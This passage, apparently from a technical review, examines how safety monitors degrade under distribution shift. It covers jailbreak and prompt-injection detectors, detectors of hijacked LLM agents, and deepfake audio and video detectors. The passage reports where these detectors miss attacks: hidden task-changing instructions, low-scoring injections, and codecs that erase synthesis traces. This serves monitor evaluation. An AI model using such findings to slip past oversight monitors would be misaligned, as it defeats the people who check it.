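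MTK's threshold was first set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, depending on the language model. The small size of the Dolly sample (200 prompts) doesn't explain the gap, because thresholds set on equally small samples of real-user prompts gave fewer false alarms.

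On Llama-2, the original threshold gave an average detection rate of 96.5% across 12 families of jailbreak, but it also flagged 23.6% of harmless real-user prompts. A new threshold based on about 1,000 real-user prompts brought the false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the average detection rate on Llama-2 fell to 57.0%.

For one of these families the AUC was 0.942, yet MTK caught only 11.4% of the attacks. The missed attacks scored in a narrow band just below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold, with a false positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4%, would have caught them all.

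### When harmful items are rare

Operators also need to know an alarm's precision, the probability that it is correct. If π is the share of harmful items, known as the base rate, then

precision = π · (detection rate) / [ π · (detection rate) + (1 − π) · (false positive rate) ]

Suppose a monitor for detecting cloned voices catches 95% of clones and flags 1% of genuine calls. Its developers test it on a dataset in which half the calls are clones, but on the phone network only one call in 1,000 is a clone. Later, background noise raises the share of genuine calls it flags to 5%.

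| Invented example, per 100,000 calls | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cloned, 1% false positives | 47,500 | 500 | 99.0% |
| One in 1,000 cloned, 1% false positives | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| One in 1,000 cloned, 5% false positives | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The monitor is equally good at its task in the first two rows, with the same AUC. The drop in precision from 99% to 8.7% comes entirely from the base rate. The noise then reduces the remaining precision by nearly four-fifths, although a change of four percentage points might look small in a test report.

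Tests of real monitors often resemble the first row. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that attackers have taken over or that behave abnormally. In test sets that also included normal behavior, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the data. One detector in their own experiments had an AUC of 0.879, but if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

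The mix of harmless sessions also affects precision. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of a harder set of harmless ones. At a fixed base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. An operator therefore needs to know what kind of harmless traffic to expect, as well as the base rate.

### What a score of 0.9 means

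Many monitors produce scores that look like probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often items are actually harmful, so that 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. The expected calibration error measures how far a monitor is from this. To calculate it, researchers group items by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of harmful items, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

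Calibration depends on the base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, gives the example of a model trained on social media posts of which 20% were unsafe, and then used when 35% are. If this is a pure label shift, the odds behind every score need the same correction:

new odds = old odds · [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

Here the correction multiplies the odds by 2.15, so a score of 0.5 should become 0.68. For the cloned-voice monitor, where the share of clones falls from half to one in 1,000, the correction divides the odds by 999, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%.

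The formula works only if the operator knows the new base rate. Zhou and Wang tried a correction that needs no labels. It treats the quarter of recordings that look most genuine as genuine and the quarter that look most fake as fake, then adjusts the scores to fit. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of recordings are genuine, this cut false alarms from 78.7% to 47.3%. In another dataset, 96% of the recordings were fake, so even the quarter that looked most genuine consisted mostly of fakes. After the correction, the detector accepted every recording as genuine.

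Unfamiliar inputs can also get confident scores, because a typical classifier has no separate measure of familiarity. A linear probe gives a score near 1 when its total is large and positive, and near 0 when it is large and negative. An input unlike anything in the training data can produce a very large total of either sign. A cloned-voice detector that had learned the silence rule would give a clone played over a loud street a score close to 0. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) similarly attributes overconfidence in image models to their reliance on fine visual patterns that change between domains.

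Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on agent sessions from four fields and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each field had been the test field once. The AUC stayed above 0.9 every time. But harmless web sessions scored on average 7.4 higher in log-odds than harmless training sessions, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of an attack by more than 1,600. The false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% on web sessions, while the detection rate fell to 34.5% on banking sessions. The researchers set each detector's threshold by the same rule, which made the threshold too low for web sessions and too high for banking sessions.

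Models that rank well are often poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision is right. On unfamiliar datasets they ranked decisions well, but even the best-calibrated had an expected calibration error of 0.206. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers of unsafe text it tested, had a comparatively high rate of errors made with over 90% confidence. Updating the underlying language model can also worsen calibration. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such changes and found that high-confidence predictions were eventually only 36% accurate.

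### Prompt-injection detectors with a fixed threshold

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released prompt-injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept it fixed on four other test sets. Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector by asking it whether each input contained an injection.

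| Test set | ProtectAI | Prompt-Guard-2, large | Prompt-Guard-2, small | Qwen2.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks (home dataset), missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks, missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents, missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Hidden instructions that change the model's task, missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
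| Harmless prompts with suspicious words, flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

The strict threshold caused many misses even in the home domain, so the change of domain doesn't explain all of them. A change of domain also didn't always make detection worse, since all four detectors did much better on jailbreaks than on the home attacks. Biswas also trained a classifier to tell the home attacks from those in each of the other three attack sets. It was almost perfect each time, so this measure of distance didn't predict that jailbreaks would be easy to detect and hidden instructions hard.

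The ProtectAI detector and the Qwen judge had similar miss rates on hidden instructions that change the task, but for different reasons. ProtectAI's AUC was 0.424, worse than guessing, and it flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents. A new threshold that flagged only 1% of them would miss 99.3% of the attacks. The judge had an AUC of 0.909 and flagged 0.1% of harmless documents, so its threshold was too high for this domain. Lowering it would catch more attacks, but an operator can't work out how many more from the AUC alone.

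The missed attacks typically scored between 0.001 and 0.007 on the three released detectors. Low scores were partly inevitable because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, but most of the misses were well below the threshold, so an operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch them. Some would have done real damage. When Biswas ran the hidden attacks on two open language models, about two in five worked, and the detectors had missed between 53% and 98% of the ones that worked.

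Biswas argues that the usual calibration error hides this danger. On scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an error of only 0.062 over all items, but 0.907 over the attacks alone. The first figure is indeed uninformative, because attacks made up only 60 of the 838 items, and a detector that scored everything at 0 would have an error of just 0.072. The second figure shows that the detector gave most attacks very low scores, which is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety. But it doesn't measure calibration in the ordinary sense, since a detector that gave every item a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated and still have an error of 0.928 on the attacks.

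### What reweighting can repair

If the mix of traffic changes, an operator may be able to choose a new threshold by reweighting old data. Priye, Wang and colleagues (*Available Guardrails*, 2026) tested this on gates, which are programs that act on a prediction only when it looks reliable enough. A gate's precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and its coverage is the share of traffic it accepts. The gates sorted requests by what the user wanted, with a precision target of 90%. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the available categories.

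When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, precision under the old thresholds fell to 75.3%. The researchers then resampled the old labelled data to match the new mix. If the out-of-scope share rises from 6.25% to 30%, for example, each out-of-scope request counts 4.8 times and every other request about 0.75 times. With the exact proportions, precision recovered to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. In practice, an operator would have to estimate the proportions. When the researchers did so with a classifier that compared old and new requests, coverage was 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

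Another experiment kept the requests the same but turned some of the gate's confident correct answers into errors. This is a concept shift, like a video site changing its policy on beauty filters. Reweighting can't correct for it, because each weight is an input's frequency in the new domain divided by its frequency in the old one. If those frequencies are the same, every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change.

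Only recalibration with new labels helped. When 5% of the confident correct answers became errors, it brought precision to 91.3%, with coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, the recalibrated gate accepted nothing because no threshold passed the test for 90% precision.

Monitoring also detected such changes slowly. In a simulation, an operator obtained labels for 5% of traffic and checked for a rise in errors at 40 points. Within 2,000 probe requests, this scheme detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time. Until it detected a change, the gate would have kept accepting requests under the old thresholds.

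### Choosing a threshold for deployment

An operator needs samples of deployment traffic even for a monitor that transfers well. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether an agent's actions serve the user's request, on a benchmark that had supplied none of its training data. Its AUC was 0.930 with a Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But under the released decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 9.6% of the sessions flagged by the Llama version would be attacks, compared with 32.0% for the Claude version.

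*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends using harmless traffic to set the threshold at a false positive rate that reviewers can handle. If a phone company has 100,000 calls a day and staff to check 200 alarms, it can handle a rate of about 0.2%. Some monitors can't reach a rate that low. If 1% of harmless calls get the highest possible score, any threshold that raises alarms at all will flag at least that 1%.

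The sample also has to be large enough. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* gives a limit on the error from a finite sample. If an operator sets a threshold to flag a share q of m independent harmless items from deployment, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true false positive rate ≤ q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For a target of 1% and 95% confidence, this limit is 5.3% with 1,000 items and 2.4% with 10,000. The limit is cautious, and the typical error with 1,000 items is only about 0.3 percentage points. But it does not cover misses, which an operator can measure only with harmful examples.

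Guaranteeing precision requires labels too. Priye and colleagues calculate that if a gate's true error rate is 5%, an operator needs 179 labelled examples of accepted traffic for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision. To certify 50 groups of users or topics separately, the operator needs 450 examples for each group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the permitted 10%, that rises to 13,407 for each group.

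A generous safety margin can sometimes make up for missing deployment data. *CARE* (2026) sets thresholds for catching omissions in medical summaries using conformal methods, which guarantee a limit on the error rate when calibration and deployment data match. When thresholds were transferred between datasets, violations stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. However, the margin made the thresholds inefficient, and *CARE* still recommends recalibrating them for a new domain.

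Systems that warn of a change in traffic also have thresholds. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that one such system raised false alarms 5.4 times as often on varied production traffic unless its threshold was recalibrated on a representative sample.

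## What happens to audio monitors when the recordings change?

An audio monitor's domain can change even if people speak exactly as before, because everything between the speaker's mouth and the monitor alters the signal. Most of the evidence comes from detectors of fake speech, which depend on small details of the signal.

### From the microphone to the monitor

This table follows a voice through a phone call to a monitor. Not every call includes every step.

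| Step | What it adds | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Echo and background noise | Fine detail, which echoes blur |
| Microphone | Electrical noise and a tone of its own | Frequencies it picks up poorly |
| Noise suppression | Processing artefacts | Background noise and some quiet speech |
| Codec | Rounding errors | Detail that listeners barely notice |
| Phone network | Gaps from lost data, further rounds of coding | Often everything above 4 kHz |
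| Resampling | Slight filtering effects | Frequencies above half the new sampling rate |
| Cutting into segments | Padding or repetition in short clips | Context, and often the silence at either end |

The first two steps combine into a simple formula. If x is the speech, h the response of the room and equipment to a single sharp click, and n the noise, the microphone records

y = x ∗ h + n

where ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the speech. The echo term can matter much more than the noise. When Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, re-recorded speech in real rooms, the EER of their best detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%, while artificial noise alone had little effect.

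Resampling can hide a mismatch. A recording with 8,000 samples per second, as on a traditional phone line, can't contain frequencies above 4 kHz. Many monitors require 16,000 samples per second, so software fills in the missing samples before the monitor processes the call. The file then has the right format, but the upper half of its frequency range is empty.

A fraudster's software can feed a cloned voice straight into a call, while a genuine voice always passes through a room and a microphone first. A detector can therefore learn to tell whether the sound passed through a room and microphone, rather than whether the voice is cloned.

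### Why compression removes traces of synthesis

An uncompressed recording with 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps). GSM, a codec for older mobile phones, uses 13 kbps. A codec at such a low rate has to discard most of the signal, and its designers choose the parts that listeners will miss least. The codec keeps the pitch, the rhythm and the broad resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. It stores high frequencies and phase (the exact alignment of the sound waves) coarsely or not at all.

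Speech synthesizers and codecs are both designed for human listeners. Synthesizer developers fix the errors that people can hear, so the remaining errors are mostly inaudible. Detectors rely on those errors to identify synthetic speech, and a codec can discard them without making the speech sound worse.

In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) give examples of the traces that speech synthesizers leave, though they work for a company that makes a detector. MeloTTS tends to leave faint regular patterns at high frequencies and in the phase. Maya1 works like a language model but predicts the codes of a neural codec, which has learned from recordings how to compress and restore sound. Its output contains that codec's rounding errors.

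Some traces of fake speech survive compression. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) compared 36 simple measurements of genuine and fake speech. Only four differed strongly, and all four described the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. Its average frequency was 666 Hz in genuine speech and 553 Hz in fakes, both well within the range of a phone line.

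A classifier that used only these four measurements had an equal error rate of 19.8% on the clean 2019 test and between 21.6% and 25.0% across seven kinds of transmission, so the clue was stable but weak. It may disappear as synthesizers get better at imitating the vocal tract.

### From the laboratory to the internet

For years, researchers trained and tested fake-speech detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a dataset from an earlier round of the challenge that later produced *ASVspoof 5*. Its genuine speech was recorded in a studio, and its fakes came from 19 synthesis methods, six in the training data and 13 in the test data. The test data therefore included new methods, but it came from the same collection of recordings as the training data.

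Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, trained twelve kinds of detector on this dataset. The best, RawGAT-ST, had an EER of 1.2% on the ASVspoof test. The researchers then built In-the-Wild, the collection on which a fixed threshold produced so many false alarms in Zhou and Wang's tests. It contains 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of genuine speech by 58 politicians and celebrities. The researchers took the fakes from clips openly advertised as fake, and looked for genuine clips with similar background noise, emotion and length.

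RawGAT-ST's EER rose to 37.2% on In-the-Wild. The lowest EER for any detector was 33.9%, and many were above 50%, so those detectors tended to rate fake speech as more genuine than real speech. More data from the old domain barely helped: when the researchers added ASVspoof's own test set to the best detector's training data, its EER was still 33.1%.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues had found one reason a year earlier, in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021). Genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 usually begin and end with longer silences than fakes, because developers of synthesizers usually trim the silence from their training data. The researchers trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence, and it had an EER of 15.1%.

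The team then tested whether full detectors used the same shortcut. RawNet2, a standard detector, had an EER of 3.6% after ordinary training and 15.5% after training on recordings without the silences. Another detector, trained with the silences, had its EER rise from 7.4% to 35.3% when the researchers removed them from only the test recordings. The small network received only the length of the silences, but full detectors could also use legitimate evidence in them, such as the faint noise of a real microphone, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of length.

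The same shortcut may help explain another result from 2022, in which cutting recordings to four seconds raised the average EER on ASVspoof from 9.9% to 18.9%. Müller and colleagues concluded that four seconds contain too little information, but a random four-second cut will also often leave out the silence at the start.

### Unfamiliar genuine speech

Results from the next ASVspoof challenge, in 2021, suggest that detectors can fail because the recordings come from new sources, not just because the fakes are of a new kind. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which entrants had to find fakes in the kinds of compressed audio common online. The lowest EER was under 1% in the preliminary test, but no entry got below 15% in the final test, which included genuine and fake speech from two collections that the challenge had never used before.

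The organisers calculated EERs for different combinations of genuine and fake speech. With genuine speech from ASVspoof 2019, the winning entry had an EER of 0.6%, even when all the fakes came from the new collections. With genuine speech from the two new collections, its EER was 17.0% and 23.4%. The fakes' scores had hardly changed, but the unfamiliar genuine speech received scores much more like those of fake speech.

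Silence was probably part of the cause again. The proportion of silence in a recording was enough to tell genuine ASVspoof speech from genuine speech in the new collections, with an EER of 12% to 14%. The entrants' detectors could have learned to treat the kind of silence found in ASVspoof as a sign of genuine speech.

A phone company that keeps updating its monitor with the latest fakes, but takes its genuine speech from an old public dataset, could still get many false alarms. It can find recordings of its own customers much more easily than recordings of fraudsters.

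### Over the telephone

Another task in the 2021 challenge used speech sent through real phone systems. The training data were all clean, but entrants could use software to imitate compression, and the top five teams all trained on altered copies of the recordings. The best entry had an EER of 1.3%. Liu and colleagues concluded that phone transmission only modestly worsens the performance of good detectors.

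Sukhdeve and colleagues trained AASIST, a widely used neural network for detecting fake speech, on clean 2019 recordings alone. Its equal error rate (EER) was 1.73% on the 2019 test but much higher on the 2021 recordings.

| Transmission | Highest frequency | Bitrate | AASIST's EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 kHz | Uncompressed | 23.7% |
| G.722 | 8 kHz | 64 kbps | 26.0% |
| Opus | 8 kHz | About 16 kbps | 36.8% |
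| G.711, A-law | 4 kHz | 64 kbps | 23.9% |
| G.711, μ-law | 4 kHz | 64 kbps | 24.5% |
| GSM | 4 kHz | 13 kbps | 35.8% |
| Public telephone network | 4 kHz | Unknown | 46.7% |

The largest increase, from 1.73% to 23.7%, occurred without any codec. According to the organisers, the 2021 recordings use the same 13 synthesis methods and the same speakers as the 2019 test. Only the individual recordings are new, so Sukhdeve and colleagues can't be right that unseen synthesis methods caused the increase.

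The removal of silences might explain a little of the rise in AASIST's EER. The study used 181,566 recordings, about 17,000 more than the challenge's preliminary and final tests contained. The extra recordings probably come from a hidden set from which the organisers had removed the silences, but they make up less than a tenth of the total. The EERs of two simpler classifiers in the same study rose by only 1.8 points, which suggests that AASIST relied on some peculiarity of the 2019 files that nobody has identified.

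The effect of the codecs is clearer. Codecs at 64 kbps added at most 2.3 points, even when they removed everything above 4 kHz. Opus and GSM, which had far lower bitrates, added 12 to 13. For this detector, coarse coding was worse than the loss of high frequencies. The ten best entries in the 2021 challenge, however, did worse on narrow-band lines than on wide-band ones, including the Opus line. Perhaps training on altered speech had made them less sensitive to coarse coding.

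The public telephone network was the worst case, and AASIST performed close to chance on it. The organisers made these calls from a mobile phone in Spain to an internet phone system, and they did not know which codecs the network applied. An operator will often not know this either.

### Two directions of codec error

A higher EER after compression doesn't reveal which kind of speech has changed. Compression might make genuine speech look fake, or fake speech look genuine. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separate the two with what they call a mixed-pair test. They compress only one class at a time. If B is a set of genuine recordings, S a set of fakes and C the codec, they compute

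H₁ = EER( C(B), S )  and  H₂ = EER( B, C(S) )

H₁ is the EER for compressed genuine speech and untouched fakes. It is high if compression makes genuine speech look fake. H₂ is the EER for untouched genuine speech and compressed fakes, and it is high if compression makes fakes look genuine. Each EER has its own best threshold, so the two are diagnostic and don't add up to the EER with both classes compressed.

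At low bitrates, the neural codecs DAC and EnCodec gave AASIST a high H₁ and a low H₂, while a third neural codec, X-Codec, had the opposite effect. When both classes were compressed with DAC at 0.5 kbps, about one five-hundredth of the uncompressed rate, AASIST's EER rose to 63.5%, which is worse than guessing. Another detector, RawNet2, had an EER of 25.7% under the same conditions.

A codec can have a low H₂ without preserving the traces of synthesis. DAC leaves traces of its own, which AASIST seems to treat as signs of a fake. AASIST would still flag a compressed clone, but it would also flag a compressed call from an honest customer. To check this explanation, the researchers drew a line through AASIST's internal representations, from the average for clean genuine speech to the average for clean fakes. DAC moved genuine speech close to the fakes along this line but hardly moved the fakes.

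The two errors would also look different to an operator with a fixed threshold. If a new codec makes genuine calls look fake, alarms increase sharply and customers complain. If it makes fakes look genuine, alarms become rarer, and the operator could easily mistake this for a fall in fraud.

Some of the damage is avoidable even at a very low bitrate. Kim and colleagues added small trainable parts to DAC and used AASIST's output to guide their training, without changing the bitrate or the format of the compressed data. At 0.5 kbps, AASIST's EER fell from 63.5% to 13.7%. RawNet2's fell from 25.7% to 13.2%, although it wasn't used in the training. Most operators of monitors can't make this change, though, because they don't control the codec.

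### Training that makes compression look fake

Neural codecs complicate training because they compress ordinary speech but also form the last stage of synthesizers such as Maya1, where the codec's decoder turns predicted codes into sound. Many of these synthesizers are proprietary, so researchers often make substitute fakes by passing real speech through a neural codec. They label the result "fake" on the reasoning that it has gone through the same kind of decoder.

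Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, argue that a detector can wrongly learn from this that traces of a codec mean fake speech. It would then flag honest callers whose phone or messaging app uses a neural codec. The researchers applied seven neural codecs to genuine and fake speech from three datasets, kept the original labels, and tested seven released detectors, three of which had trained on substitute fakes.

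One of those three, XLS-R-2B, had an EER of 1.0% on the original recordings in the Fake-or-Real dataset and an average EER of 51.2% after neural compression. On compressed ASVspoof 2019 recordings, the three detectors had average EERs between 17.6% and 30.2%, compared with 6.2% to 9.3% for the other four. On compressed In-the-Wild recordings, the two groups overlapped, with averages between about 24% and 38%. Before compression, the three detectors and one of the other four had EERs below 10% on In-the-Wild, while the remaining detectors were already above 36%.

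These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. An EER doesn't count false alarms on genuine speech, so the direction of the error is only inferred. The detectors also differ in size, design and the rest of their training data. A mixed-pair test on the same detectors would show the direction of the error, and training one detector with and without the substitute fakes would show whether those fakes cause it.

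The substitute fakes serve their intended purpose. On CodecFake+, which includes speech from real codec-based synthesizers, XLS-R-2B had an EER of 3.7%, while the four detectors not trained on the substitutes had EERs between 24.3% and 44.9%. On uncompressed In-the-Wild recordings, XLS-R-2B had an EER of 1.3%, compared with 33.9% for the best detector of 2022. But the wider problem remains. Singh and colleagues note that audio detectors lost about half their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024.

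Abdullah and colleagues also tried compressing both real and fake recordings during training, so that codec traces would no longer predict the label. This reduced a detector's average EER on compressed Fake-or-Real recordings from 41.9% to 9.8%. But its EER rose from 8.3% to 18.0% on uncompressed In-the-Wild recordings, and from 21.8% to 31.3% on CodecFake+. Which training is better depends on the calls the detector will screen. If honest customers' speech never passes through a neural codec, codec traces are good evidence of a fake.

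### One detector on 31 datasets

Recordings can change in many ways besides their codec. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) introduced a toolkit that runs a detector on 31 datasets with one fixed threshold. They tried it on a detector based on a model pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. The detector was trained to tell real speech from fake using only ASVspoof 2019.

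| Recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 | Over 90% |
| Singing, real and fake | 85% |
| Fakes in many languages (MLAAD) | 80% |
| Celebrities recorded outside the studio (SpoofCeleb) | Near chance |
| Fakes from newer synthesis methods (DFADD) | 42% |
| Japanese speech (SRC4VC) | 26% |
| Real speech after enhancement software | 18% |
| Real speech replayed through a loudspeaker | 8.7% |
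| Real speech resynthesized by a vocoder (WaveFake) | 2% |

The detector did better on singing, which was not in its training data, than on ordinary speech recorded outside a studio. It didn't always fail on new synthesis methods either. It was 96% accurate on another dataset of fakes from diffusion models, one of the newer techniques. Language may not be the main reason for the low score on Japanese, because those recordings were also made outside a studio.

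All the speech in the last three rows is real, so every error there is a false alarm. A vocoder is the part of many synthesizers that turns a description of a sound into a waveform, and here it resynthesized real speech. The 2% accuracy on this speech depends on Zhu and colleagues' decision to label it real because neither the words nor the speaker changed. Under a policy that treats any resynthesized audio as fake, the same output would be 98% correct.

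The 82% false positive rate on enhanced speech is harder to excuse because video-conferencing software routinely cleans up people's voices. The result for replayed speech fits what Müller and colleagues observed in their replay study, which is that detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 can learn to treat poor sound quality as a sign of a fake and then flag almost anything played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

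Some of the low accuracies may come only from a threshold shift, but for sounds other than speech Zhu and colleagues also report AUC and EER, which don't depend on a preset threshold. On four test sets of real and generated sound effects and environmental noise, the detector's average AUC was 0.50, which is chance level, and its average EER was 51.7%. Moving the threshold would not have helped, because what the detector had learned about fake speech was of almost no use for other sounds.

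### Toxic speech and faulty machines

Monitors that detect harmful content should have different weaknesses from detectors of cloned voices. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana et al., 2024) describes a toxic-speech classifier from the games company Roblox and points out that toxicity depends heavily on what people say. Codecs are designed to keep speech intelligible, so compression should harm such a monitor less than it harms a cloned-voice detector. A change of language, however, changes most of what the monitor relies on.

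Researchers at Meta trained MuTox, a classifier of toxic speech, on English and Spanish and then tested it on other languages without further training (*Seamless*, 2023). MuTox consists of an encoder, which turns a recording into a vector of fixed length, and a small network that classifies the vector. The classifier can work in a new language if the encoder gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors in every language, because the small network then doesn't have to handle differences between languages. An alternative is to transcribe the speech for a text monitor, but the quality of transcription varies between languages.

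*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli et al., 2024) reports that its classifier performs about as well as trainable text classifiers while covering more than ten times as many languages. Its F1 score was on average double that of a system that looks for words on a list. This average is encouraging, but an operator who needs a monitor for Bengali has to know the error rates for Bengali.

The problem is more extreme for monitors that detect faults in factory machines by sound. Faults are rare, so developers usually train these monitors only on normal sounds, and unfamiliar sounds trigger an alarm. Any change in the domain can therefore look like a fault. *Improving Anomalous Sound Detection through Pseudo-anomalous Set Selection and Pseudo-label Utilization* (2025) lists maintenance work, background noise and changed operating conditions among the causes of such changes.

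The annual DCASE challenge in sound analysis deliberately includes this mismatch. In the editions from 2022 to 2024, entrants had 1,000 recordings of each type of machine running normally, 990 from the original conditions and only 10 from the new ones. Half of the test recordings came from each set of conditions, and they weren't labelled to show which. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026) describes the addition of a second microphone farther from the machine. It picks up relatively more of the surroundings, so a monitor can compare the two recordings to distinguish the machine's sounds from those of the rest of the factory.

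## What happens to video monitors when the generator, camera or compression changes?

Fake-video detectors, like fake-speech detectors, rely on small traces that depend on the software that made the clip and how it was stored. Video also varies in resolution and frame rate.

### What a detector can pick up

Most early deepfakes were face swaps, in which software generates a face, pastes it into a real frame and smooths the join. A detector can look for the blending edge, where sharpness, colour or noise changes around the face. A text-to-video generator makes the whole frame at once, so its clips have no such edge, and a detector that relies on one can miss them. Even in a face swap, shrinking or compressing the frame can blur away the thin edge.

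Other detectors look for frequency patterns. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine texture. Many generators enlarge a small internal representation to full size, which can leave a faint regular grid, visible as isolated peaks in the image's spectrum. *Seeing What Matters* (2025) found that compression weakens most of these peaks, though some diagonal ones survive. Compression also adds strong peaks to both real and generated video, because codecs process each frame in blocks. According to *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026), motion blur, compression and rescaling make the spectra of real and generated video more alike than those of real and generated photographs, which helps explain why image detectors do badly on video frames.

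Resizing also disturbs fine patterns. In *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026), detectors trained on 720p video did much worse at lower resolutions, and vice versa.

Motion between frames is another source of evidence. Many generators compress several consecutive frames into one unit and later expand it. *The Rhythm of Generated Video* (2026) found that this makes the predictability of frames rise and fall at a regular interval set by the generator's design. Passing ordinary camera footage through the component that compresses and expands frames produced the same pattern. The pattern persisted across codecs, but the kind of encoding used to deliver video to viewers could erase it.

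The measured motion also depends on the time between frames. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) compared two motion-based detectors, D3 and STALL, on clips from ten generators. When the real comparison clips were at 3 frames per second, D3's AUC was about 0.99 for every generator and STALL's was between 0.78 and 0.85. With a different set of real clips at 24 frames per second, both detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.88. The two sets also differed in content, so frame rate may not explain the whole change, but D3's near-perfect result depended heavily on the choice of real clips.

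*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose AUC varied by at most one point across sampling rates of 2, 4 and 8 frames per second. But the researchers retrained it at each rate, so the result doesn't show that it tolerates a mismatch between training and deployment frame rates.

### The same fakes, compressed harder

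H.264, a very common video codec, splits each block of a frame into frequency components and rounds them. If c is the size of a component and q the rounding step, the decoder recovers

q · round(c/q)

Compression rounds any component smaller than half the quantization step to zero. The constant rate factor (CRF) controls the step, which doubles roughly every six points, so the step at CRF 40 is about seven times as large as at CRF 23. A trace of size 3 would survive in distorted form with a step of 4 but vanish with a step of 28.

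*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (Aliyev and Rustamov, 2026) measured the effect of compression on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of real videos and copies in which software has swapped the face or changed its expression. Three existing detectors were trained at CRF 23 and tested on the same videos at CRF 23 and CRF 40. At CRF 40, AUC was lower by 12.8 points for Xception (0.866), 13.2 points for F3-Net (0.860) and 21.9 points for FreqNet (0.768). F3-Net and FreqNet were designed to use frequency patterns, but this did not protect them from the drop in this test.

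Training on several compression levels removed most of the loss in performance. EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, had an AUC of about 0.96 at CRF 40 when trained on uncompressed video and five levels of H.264 compression. That was 9.75 points higher than when it was trained only at CRF 23. Without CRF 40 in the training data, the network kept an estimated 88% of this gain (uncertainty range 75% to 103%).

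The type of compression in the training data mattered more than the heaviest level. Two codecs can cause the same average distortion and still leave different traces in an image. When Aliyev and Rustamov replaced the H.264 training videos with JPEG versions of the same frames, matched for average distortion, AUC at CRF 40 fell by 7.48 points. Their figures imply that the JPEG-trained networks were only about 1.7 points better than the network trained at CRF 23 alone.

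The benefit of training on several compression levels did not carry over to other collections. On DeepFakeDetection, whose videos come from a similar production process, the networks trained this way lost 13 to 19 points between CRF 23 and CRF 40, compared with 2 to 5 on FaceForensics++. On 1,000 videos from a third collection, DFDC, the EfficientNet trained on several levels scored 11.7 points lower than the one trained only at CRF 23. This comparison was exploratory and the cause is unknown, but an operator can't assume that varied compression in training will help with videos that also differ in other ways.

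### Seven new generators

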